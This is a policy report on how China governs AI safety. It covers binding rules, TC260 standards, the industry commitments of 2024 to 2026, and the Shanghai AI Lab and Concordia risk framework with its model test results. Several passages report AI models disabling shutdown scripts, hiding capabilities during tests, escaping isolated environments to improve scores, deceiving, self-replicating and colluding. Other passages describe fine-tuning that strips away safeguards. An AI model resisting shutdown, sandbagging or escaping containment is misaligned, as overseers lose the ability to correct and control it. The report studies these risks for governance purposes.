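# Chinese industry AI safety commitments and their relation to standards and law

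## Who governs AI safety in China, and with what instruments?

Chinese industry AI safety commitments are public promises by Chinese AI companies about how they will test, secure and oversee their models. Two documents are central. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the AI Safety Commitments ("the Commitments") of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed industry body. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework ("the Risk Framework") for developers to adopt, and a second version followed in July 2026. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and those close to them. The gravest concerns are that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could escape human control.

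Neither document is legally binding, but both exist alongside binding rules and a large body of technical standards and official guidance. The most important government bodies here are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the industry's growth and conduct.

### Binding rules

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC introduced in August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes it as the country's first comprehensive regulation of generative AI offered to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. To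 pass, the provider must show that the model meets Article 4, which requires it to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, deal fairly in commercial settings, respect individuals' rights, and be reasonably transparent and reliable.

This assessment is a real check, and stricter than what most countries had in 2023, but it applies only at public release. Models that a company trains and uses only in-house do not go through it, and the list in Article 4 gives assessors no particular reason to check whether a model could help with a pathogen. Concern about political content explains much of this. Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that controlling such content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

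The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, ranks higher than the Interim Measures but requires less of AI developers. Lawmakers revised it on 28 October 2025, adding Article 20 on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article commits the government to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. It places no new obligations on developers, but it puts AI risk monitoring into a national statute, where later regulations can refer to it.

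Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophic ones. The leadership has paid some attention to catastrophic harms. In February 2025, the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese officials have not yet written a binding rule requiring developers to test for catastrophic dangers.

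### Standards and guidance

Chinese national standards are either mandatory or recommended. Companies must meet mandatory standards, which carry the prefix GB. Recommended standards carry the prefix GB/T and are formally voluntary, but regulators can use them when they assess a service. Frameworks and practice guides rank below both types of standard. They are not binding and often serve as a plan for future standards.

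Of the bodies that write these instruments, TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, is the most important for AI safety. The Standardization Administration formed it, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), but it works under the CAC. It has since set up a working group, WG9, solely for AI safety. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #26* that this may speed up national standards.

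The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, dates from April 2025 and is the clearest example of a voluntary text with regulatory weight. It covers training data collection, model evaluation and monitoring after launch, and lists 31 categories of risk in five groups: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. These groups closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures, and the standard turns the article's general aims into concrete criteria, some with numerical thresholds, for the assessment that a provider must pass before release. Companies may decline to follow the standard, but they must still satisfy the CAC, and the standard is the best available description of what the CAC will accept. The five groups do not include catastrophic misuse or loss of control.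 Zhang and colleagues still find the thresholds somewhat encouraging, because regulators who set a pass mark for one kind of test could set one for another.

TC260 addresses the larger risks in a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It has issued three versions, each during China's annual Cybersecurity Week.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a "toolbox" rather than hard law, with a list of risks, principles and general countermeasures intended to prepare for more detailed rules. The framework treated AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario. It offered little on open-weight models, which developers cannot take back after release because anyone can download their parameters.

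Version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, went further on both. TC260 put loss of control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The committee wrote that models can give terrorists access to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to leave such sensitive material out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer regard the passages on open-weight models as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. TC260 worried that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. Its only remedy was a call for better assessment of how flaws spread, which does not address criminal use.

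Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the state news agency's site, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technical support among the bodies that helped draft it under the CAC's guidance. Much of the new material concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and a nine-page annex sets out how to manage their risks.

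TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also no longer treats loss of control as only a distant possibility. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, recognised a test and hid what they could do, or broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to improve a test score. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that there is reason for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control the pace. The framework also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk.

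TC260 now criticizes both closed and open models. Vendors design the safeguards of closed models themselves, and those safeguards are opaque to users and hard for outsiders to audit. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and no developer can repair every copy. By criticizing both, TC260 treats open release as a risk to manage and gives no grounds for forbidding it. This matters because China's leading companies release many of their best models openly.

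Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 of the framework a benchmark that is not mandatory but that regulators may follow when they supervise products (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The record of the earlier versions supports this view. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding tools much faster than the United States does with the comparable framework from its own standards institute. However, the labelling standards regulate content, and the framework's passages on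 weapons and loss of control have not yet led to standards that are in effect.

The framework also has a diplomatic use. The day after version 3.0 was released, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down. The spokesman cited the new text as part of China's answer, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The framework may therefore be written partly for foreign readers, though Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be aimed mainly at Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers.

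### The bodies behind the voluntary commitments

The voluntary documents come from a different set of institutions, and they stand at very different distances from the state.

MIIT has its own research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs the secretariat of the AIIA, the alliance under whose name the companies signed the Commitments. The alliance's members are companies and research bodies, but CAICT does its daily work. CAICT also tests models. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high-risk, partly because people without expertise could often get complete attack code from them. In February 2026 it issued a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark. The first version covered content, resistance to attack and safety in use. Concordia AI reports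 that the second pays much more attention to frontier risks.

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in France (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). CnAISDA presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It is only loosely comparable, since Britain's institute is part of a government department, while CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions whose Chinese name ends in "research network". Its standing comes largely from the people involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, all of whom have government connections. CnAISDA convened the session at the July 2025 World AI Conference where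 an expanded version of the AIIA's Commitments appeared.

Shanghai AI Lab is a non-profit research institute backed by Shanghai's city government, but it is not a regulator. It builds its own models, so it writes about their risks as a developer as well as an observer.

Concordia AI is the furthest from the state. It describes its work as independent evaluation and runs a public platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. The platform reached its second version in July 2026. Concordia also holds an annual safety forum and publishes the English-language newsletter *AI Safety in China*. It co-wrote the Risk Framework and is one of the main sources on Chinese AI safety for foreign readers, and this section relies on it for several facts. Its reporting is detailed and cites its documents, but Concordia has an interest in the success of the approach it promotes.

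Different officials handle companies' promises to the AIIA and their CAC assessments. The Commitments came through CAICT, and therefore MIIT, while the standards that affect a company's licence to operate come from TC260, and therefore the CAC. This division is not strict, because MIIT formed its own AI standards committee in December 2024, the same month the companies signed the Commitments.

### Self-regulation under a ministry's institute

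Some observers treat voluntary commitments as a third path, separate from both law and standards. The case for this view is that, as described above, the binding rules and the main recommended standard barely cover catastrophic misuse, and the official text that does cover it is not binding. A voluntary document can fill this gap quickly because it needs only the agreement of those who write or sign it. Zhang and colleagues classify the Commitments and the Risk Framework as self-governance, and see the Risk Framework as a shift from content moderation to catastrophic risk.

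TC260's framework gave industry self-regulation a place beside government oversight in version 1.0 (English text in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*) and kept it there in version 3.0. Yet self-regulation may not stay separate from formal standards-setting for long. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio's site, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a different body from the AIIA, said that such groups can bring users and security firms together to write association standards, which can go on to become industry or even national standards.

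"Self-regulation" is an awkward word for what the AIIA does, because CAICT keeps the list of signatories, tests some of their models and answers to the ministry that oversees their industry. Companies therefore have reasons to sign that have little to do with their views on safety, and a signature is weaker evidence of conviction than it would be from a firm acting unprompted. CAICT's role also provides a monitor with technical skill and official standing, whereas companies regulating themselves alone write the promise, decide whether they have kept it, and can drop it once it becomes expensive. However, CAICT's leverage is informal. The CAC controls the security assessment that can keep a generative AI service off the market, and the Interim Measures do not make that assessment depend on whether a company has signed or kept the Commitments.

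## What did the companies promise, and what have they shown?

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is a short document with a preamble, six promises and a list of signatories. In the preamble, the companies adopt the promises as their code of conduct and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". The document names no overseer, sets no dates and provides for no penalty. No regulator enforces the Commitments, so their worth depends on how precise the promises are and whether anyone outside a company can check them.

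The seventeen first signatories include most of China's leading model developers. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, signed, as did the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. (The English translation lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal rendering of its Chinese name.) Moonshot AI did not sign at first, although *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) described its reasoning model, like DeepSeek's, as a competitor to OpenAI's. Several other signatories, including the security firm 360 and the phone operator China Mobile, do not work mainly on frontier AI. The same six promises therefore have to suit very different businesses, which may be one reason they are so general.

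### The six promises

Each company first promises to name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, manage risk throughout development and deployment, and define "realistic safety risk baselines", which are minimum levels of safety that the company chooses for itself. A company would keep this promise by naming the person, giving the team the power to delay a release, and writing the baselines down. Outsiders can check the name if the company publishes it, but they cannot easily see whether the team has any power. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how industry manages AI safety, a single business department usually manages AI safety in large companies and struggles to coordinate research, IT and legal staff across the group.

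The baselines could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because a baseline on dangerous capabilities would be close to a limit on what a company may release. However, the companies did not promise to publish their baselines or to cover any particular danger. To illustrate how companies set baselines, CAICT cites Alibaba's compliance requirements on personal information, content safety, model security and intellectual property, but its example for frontier risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks is OpenAI.

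As part of their promise on organisation, the companies also committed to "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". They did not define "appropriate", so almost any precaution would satisfy the wording. A serious measure for an open-weight model would be to test before release how easily someone could remove its safeguards. CAICT concedes that simple protections added at the developer's end do not work well for open models.

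Testing is the only one of the six promises tied to a particular moment. The companies promise to have specialists attack their models, a practice called red-teaming, "prior to their release or update". A dated test report for each release would show that a company had done so. But the companies did not promise to publish results, use an independent tester, set a pass mark or hold back a model that does badly. Their listed priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks. Outsiders can test a model's safety once it is available, but that does not show whether the company tested it beforehand. Comparing companies is also hard because, according to CAICT, the industry has not agreed on test methods or data.

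The companies promised to manage risk across the whole life of a system, but to test models only before a release or an update. Zhang and colleagues quote the signatories as pledging continuous testing throughout a model's life, including "alignment checks" (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but those words are not in the Commitments. Translation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 2025 Commitments Framework, which CAICT published in Chinese and English as CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), has nearly the same testing clause as the 2024 Commitments, and it includes neither continuous testing nor alignment checks.

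The signatories promise to detect and deal with data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to corrupt the model. They also promise to encrypt the data their services handle, restrict access to it, and stop models from revealing private information. Chinese data and privacy law already requires much of this. An auditor with access to a company's systems could verify most of it, but the public usually learns of a problem only when data leaks. Outsiders can sometimes infer more from the model itself. CAICT cites a study led by Tsinghua University that classified 46.6% of the Chinese word fragments in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models as polluted. This is evidence of poor source material, but it cannot show whether a company looks for deliberate poisoning.

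Under the infrastructure commitment, companies agree to monitor the software and hardware on which AI systems run, carry out "regular and dynamic security penetration tests", in which testers try to break in, and prepare an incident response plan with clear responsibilities. Test records and a written plan would be good evidence, but companies have sound reasons to keep them confidential. The signatories also promise to report vulnerabilities but do not say to whom. Some clearly do such work. CAICT describes iFlytek's code audits and penetration tests on its model-training platform, and a Tencent tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for weaknesses. This work makes a model harder to steal or sabotage but does not limit what it will do for an ordinary user.

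The promise on transparency is the easiest for outsiders to check. The companies say they will disclose their safety measures, describe each model's capabilities and limits, and tell the public about potential risks through model documentation or service agreements. Anyone can see whether such a document exists, but a general warning about errors would arguably be enough to keep the promise. Zhang and colleagues note reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. Those results are among the most important facts a frontier developer could disclose, yet it would be hard to prove from the wording that DeepSeek broke its promise.

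The companies touch on loss of control only in their last promise, on frontier safety research. They agree to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements in frontier applications", giving AI agents and robots as examples, and to share their findings with the public. Outsiders can count a company's published papers, but they cannot know what findings it withheld. A company could find that its agent resisted shutdown, publish the result, release the agent unchanged and still have kept this promise in full.

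### The comparison with Seoul

Seven months before the Chinese Commitments, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The 16 companies that signed included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies. CAICT counted 20 signatories by September 2025.

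The Seoul signatories promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Chinese text contains neither promise. Suppose a company's red team finds that a new model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. If the company signed in Seoul, it has to compare the finding with its published threshold and stop if it cannot bring the risk down. If it signed only the Chinese text, running the test fulfills its promise on testing, and that promise does not prevent it from releasing the model.

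Singer nonetheless argues that the two texts converge. Both sets of companies promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, internal safety structures, and research into risks. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. This would fit a pattern in which China launches its own version of an initiative before joining the international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. On this view, the Commitments could prepare Chinese companies to sign the Seoul text later.

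Singer also acknowledges that the Chinese companies promise more on data and infrastructure security and specifically address open-source models, while the Seoul text centers on red lines. Singer explains the differences in economic terms, arguing that the Chinese government wanted to show it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic years, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive.

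There is a good case that the Commitments are converging with the Seoul text on procedures. The shared wording suggests that the drafters worked from that text, but if they did, they must have seen the thresholds and the promise to stop, and they probably left both out deliberately. This weakens the idea that the Commitments are a step towards the Seoul text, because the missing parts are the ones that could force a company to give up a product.

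The Seoul text is stronger, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described compliance with it as patchy worldwide and said that none of its Chinese signatories had fulfilled it. That assessment dates from October 2025 and does not cover Zhipu's later work under its new name, Z.AI.

### The 2025 Commitments Framework

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui presented the expanded text with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another state research institute. Most of it was already in the 2024 version. The first five promises, on organisation, testing, data, infrastructure and transparency, have only small changes, such as "security and safety" in place of "safety" in the English text. The drafters added no thresholds, no duty to publish test results and no promise to withhold a dangerous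 model.

They did rewrite the promise on frontier research. They replaced the passage on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots with a promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The new wording is stronger in one respect, since it commits companies to prevent a harm as well as study it. However, it does not say which scenarios are high-risk, so a company could apply it to financial fraud and ignore biological weapons. The rewrite also removed the only reference to AI that people cannot control. The timing was odd, because TC260 made loss of control more prominent in its own framework less than two months later.

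The added seventh promise, on international cooperation, covers taking part in global discussions of AI safety, sharing experience of how to assess and control risks, and improving public understanding and skills so that fewer people are left behind. Outsiders can see who attends conferences and who runs training courses, but a company could do all of this without making any of its models safer. Elmgren and colleagues describe the overall change as only slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. The preamble presents self-discipline as a way to win the trust of society in the Chinese version and of "the international community" in the English one, which gives some idea of the intended audience.

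Accounts differ on who signed this text. Elmgren and colleagues treat it as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. Zhang and colleagues write that five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the update. A reader commenting on the Elmgren article objected that the text was only a plan for the alliance's future work, so companies could not be expected to have signed it yet.

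CAICT's documents settle most of the disagreement. The 2025 text is written in the name of CnAISDA's members, and CAICT published it without a list of companies. In January 2026 CAICT reported that 22 companies had signed the Commitments of December 2024, the original 17 plus five, so the five newcomers most likely joined the 2024 text. DeepSeek's absence from the 2025 text is weak evidence that it had lost interest, since the published version names no companies. The reader was probably right about the signatures but wrong to call the text a work plan, because CnAISDA's members make promises in it, in much the same words as the companies had used.

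### The disclosures of July 2025

The best evidence of what companies have done comes from a disclosure exercise in the same month. According to CAICT, 18 companies described how they were carrying out the six promises of 2024, and the AIIA published the results on a public website. CAICT counts 43 practices, including the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response arrangements. If each practice came from only one company, the companies disclosed an average of between two and three practices each, fewer than the number of promises.

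CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies or reproduce their disclosures. The reader who disputed the second round wrote that DeepSeek was one of them and linked to the AIIA's website. This is plausible because DeepSeek had signed the original text, but a comment beneath an article is weak evidence, and it gives no detail of what DeepSeek disclosed.

The companies wrote their own disclosures, and CAICT reports no independent check of them. When it presented the 2025 text, CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and on "testing and verification" (测试验证). In its report six months later, CAICT still described such checks as a future step. It suggested that trials in controlled settings and cooperation with third parties could ensure that the disclosures were true and had practical effect. The report came out too early to show whether companies disclosed again in July 2026.

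The exercise still has some value, because a company that has publicly described its red-teaming or its baselines has made a specific claim that a journalist, a rival or a former employee can dispute. Most signatories seem to have taken part, although the comparison is loose because the count of 18 dates from July 2025 and the count of 22 from January 2026. CAICT has the skill to test the claims, but it is close to the companies. In the preface to its report, it thanks four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their help.

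### The 2026 convention on AI agents

The newest promises came on 4 November 2026, when CAICT and a group of companies issued a self-discipline convention on developing AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), a news item based on CAICT's announcement, names 18 of the 20 organisations that drafted it. The 18 include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ant, Xiaomi and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. DeepSeek and Zhipu are not among those named.

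The convention has closer ties to government policy than the Commitments had. CAICT presents it as a way to carry out the call for stronger industry self-discipline in official guidelines on agents. The CAC, MIIT and the state planning commission jointly issued those guidelines that May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, spoke at the forum where the convention appeared, according to 崔's report for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026).

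Much of the convention is about making agents useful. Its eight measures include shared infrastructure, compatibility between different companies' agents, and wider use in industry. The safety measure is more specific than anything about agents in the Commitments. A second article, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026), quotes its main points. Signatories are to develop forward-looking risk assessment, monitoring of running agents, controls on their behaviour, and automatic cut-offs for abnormal events. They are also to try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, and to build a joint system for sharing risk information and responding to risks. The stated aim is to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or going out of control.

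Loss of control has therefore returned, sixteen months after it was left out of the 2025 text, and now comes with technical measures. In 2024 the companies had promised only to assess "uncontrollable elements". An inspector could check whether a company has an automatic cut-off and test it. But the passages that 崔 quotes do not define what counts as abnormal or specify how quickly an agent must stop. 快科技 reports that the drafters promise to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, which is little more than the signatories of the Commitments offered in 2024. The measures may also be ahead of what companies are doing, since CAICT's vice-president Ao Li told 崔 that connections between agents, especially across companies and platforms, were still in technical trials.

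Chinese industry bodies can write stricter pacts than this. In July 2026, 31 internet companies signed one on personal data and AI agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The following month, the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a convention on agents that make payments. Members must report to the association before offering the public any service in which an agent starts a payment by itself, according to 第一财经's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026). They must also pass business reviews and safety tests, and have human support and a way to reverse the rollout. Payment firms need a licence for their core business, so their association is in a stronger position than the AIIA. Even so, the duty to report in advance is simple to check, because the association can compare services on the market with the reports it has received.

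## How does the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework work, and who uses it?

Unlike the Commitments, the Risk Framework defines unacceptable danger and advises developers on what to do when a model comes close to it. AI45Lab's *Publications*, a list on Shanghai AI Lab's project site, gives the six stages of Version 1.0 as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Version 2.0, of July 2026, keeps these stages and the system of red and yellow lines, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a companion text for open-weight models that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu).

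### The six stages

A hypothetical example shows how the stages fit together. A company has trained a model that is unusually good at planning laboratory experiments and wants to offer it through its own website.

The company starts by listing what could go wrong. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, divides risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control, and it can happen gradually or through active resistance. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgments, for instance in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads through institutions that are not ready for it. For the laboratory model, the main concern is misuse by someone trying to make a biological weapon.

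The framework next sets two kinds of threshold. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning of one. In biology, a red line would be an attack with a weapon that a model helped to build. A yellow line would be a model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, because that skill could make such a weapon much easier to develop. Version 2.0 specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

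To judge how close a model is to a red line, the developer considers three things together:

- The deployment environment is where the model runs, under what rules and with what oversight.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards.

The laboratory model might be fairly safe on a hospital's internal network with thirty known users but much more dangerous on a public website, even though its capability is the same.

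In the analysis stage, the company tests whether the model has crossed a yellow line. Tse and colleagues recommend doing this before development, before release and continuously afterwards. If the laboratory model corrects faulty protocols as well as a trained specialist does, it has crossed the yellow line, which serves as a warning to the company.

In evaluation, the developer uses the test results to decide how to proceed. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone, such as the laboratory model, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a model in the red zone, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

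The company therefore turns to mitigation. For the yellow zone, version 2.0 of the framework relies on user identity checks, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. The company admits only verified researchers, blocks dangerous requests and tests again, repeating the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable.

To govern this process, the framework focuses on risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability within the company. In the hypothetical example, a review board would confirm the yellow rating, so the team that wants to launch the product would not decide alone.

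A developer that followed this procedure would have to hold back some models, but it also does the rating itself. A company under commercial pressure could describe its website as well supervised and put the laboratory model in the green zone.

### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Lab, which wrote the framework, has also applied it to other developers' models. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests covered seven risk areas.

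| Risk area | What the lab tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model over the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge and willingness to refuse; finding errors in biological protocols | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
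| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; hiding abilities during a test | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's aims while pursuing a hidden one | No model over the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Committing fraud as a group of AI agents | No zone assigned |

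No model crossed a red line. Results for the reasoning models in the table, which work through a problem step by step before answering, suggest that some dangers grow with this ability. The lab also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

The lab calls its boundaries preliminary. It could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry, and said any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. It did not assign collusion a zone because that risk depends on more than the capability of a single model.

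The persuasion result shows how far the framework was from ordinary practice. If most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone, their developers should have been controlling their deployment under the framework. But only five of the 18 were closed, so several of the yellow-zone models must have been available for anyone to download.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, available by 31 January 2026, for version 1.5 of the same report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Eight of the models came from six Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu), and none came from DeepSeek. The team updated five of the seven areas but not biology and chemistry, where the first report had left the most doubt. The 2025 report's overview gave a zone for most risks, but the new overview gives none, so the two are hard to compare directly.

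For cyber offence, the team added 17 complex scenarios, bringing its set of simulated targets to 32. In a separate set of hacking challenges, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They rarely succeeded after a failed first attempt because they were poor at correcting their own errors.

Other results were more worrying. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation. Further training made models dishonest, even on unrelated subjects, when only 1–5% of the data was flawed. Liu and colleagues also found that some agents that build up their own memories and tools learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools. Reminding these agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. However, agents that took part in Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, showed no clear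 loss of safety.

Version 1.5 also tested remedies. One training method reduced models' ability to shift one another's opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. In another exercise, some models attacked a system while others defended it, and this competition helped the defenders repair more of the system's weaknesses.

Newer models appear riskier. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

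### Models that anyone can download

The companion text appeared in November 2026 and deals with open-weight models, for which controlled deployment is hardest. Identity checks, filters and customer oversight all require users to access the model through the developer. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines without these controls.

Developers can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on a few harmful examples removed this behaviour. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have also failed, in some cases after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. The companion describes filtering hazardous material out of the original training data as more durable, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Even then, a user can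 supply the missing information, and the model may be able to use it.

They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Testers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after modifying it, because its behaviour on release shows only part of the danger. Users who cannot modify a model themselves can also pose a risk, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for everyone.

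The companion adds societal resilience to the original three dimensions of environment, threat sources and capability. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI, for example through good cyber defences or screening of DNA orders. A model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the original three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. Open release can increase resilience, since defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems.

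This makes sense in principle but is hard to apply. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement but do not say how much lower the thresholds should be, or whose resilience counts when a release reaches every country at once. A developer that wanted to publish could cite the resilience of the best-prepared countries, even though the greatest harm might occur in the least prepared.

The companion also recommends comparing each model with what is already available. A release that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures. Developers could abuse this comparison, because each release may add little to the one before. The companion acknowledges that small increases can add up and advises developers to review the overall trend periodically.

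A model's risk zone determines how its developer handles open weights. In the green zone, the developer can release the weights in full, but only if the risk from deliberately modified versions would also be broadly acceptable. In the yellow zone, it can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer the model through its own service while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If the danger becomes clear only after publication, much of the response falls to the platforms that host copies.

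The companion does not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence of such an effect. This is debatable, because a company that discovers its model tends to resist shutdown cannot withdraw every copy if the model is open, as it could if the model were closed.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The companion's main practical example is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced on 14 August 2026. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It then widened access, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

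Z.AI had good reason for caution. *GLM-5.3*, the model card published with the weights, reports the company's own test results. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, up from 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The two American models were still well ahead on ExploitBench, scoring above 76.

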